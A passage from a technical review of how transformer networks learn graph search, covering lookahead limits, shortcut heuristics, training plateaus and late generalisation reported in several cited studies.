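These assumptions leave out much of what makes the task hard in practice, such as learning to read the edge list. The result covers new connections among N nodes but not graphs with more than N nodes. The loss accepts any move that depth-first search allows, including one into a dead end, so it doesn't test whether the network can choose the right branch in advance. Ma and Sojoudi show that a network with k layers can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead, or 9 steps for six layers, but they do not prove that training finds such a network.

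*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the depth of the training trees determines which moves a network learns. After training on trees of depth one, the network does not reliably move back up from a node below the root after trying all that node's children. Further training on trees of depth two teaches it this move, and it then generalises to deeper trees.

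### What longer training repaired

More training on the same distribution did not remove the shortcuts in these experiments. After 883 million naive examples, the search network still guessed on questions with a lookahead of 5, which were too rare to affect its loss much. Ye and colleagues trained on a billion random graphs and also did not get a network that could solve chains. Weight decay could do little in that run, because the half-life of a weight was 69 million steps and the run lasted one million.

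Longer training did help when the training graphs were suitable. In a one-layer network, the degree rule strengthened for roughly the first 200 of 10,000 steps and then weakened, so an early measurement would have overstated its importance. Saparov and colleagues' networks often stayed on a plateau before learning the balanced task, and some were still there when training stopped. Like those in Trainin and colleagues' runs, these plateaus were not grokking.

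Ma and Sojoudi report a clearer late improvement. On 300 random graphs of 16 nodes, their model chose a valid move in almost every situation after the equivalent of about 800 steps at their step size. The exceptions were nodes with an edge back to the node the search had come from. Both attention heads gave that earlier node points, so the model could return to it too soon. As training continued, unvisited children gained points faster, and after about 400,000 steps the model chose correctly in these cases too. The training graph contains no such edges, so this was late generalisation to a new situation. Calling it grokking would require knowing when training accuracy reached its ceiling, which the paper doesn't report.
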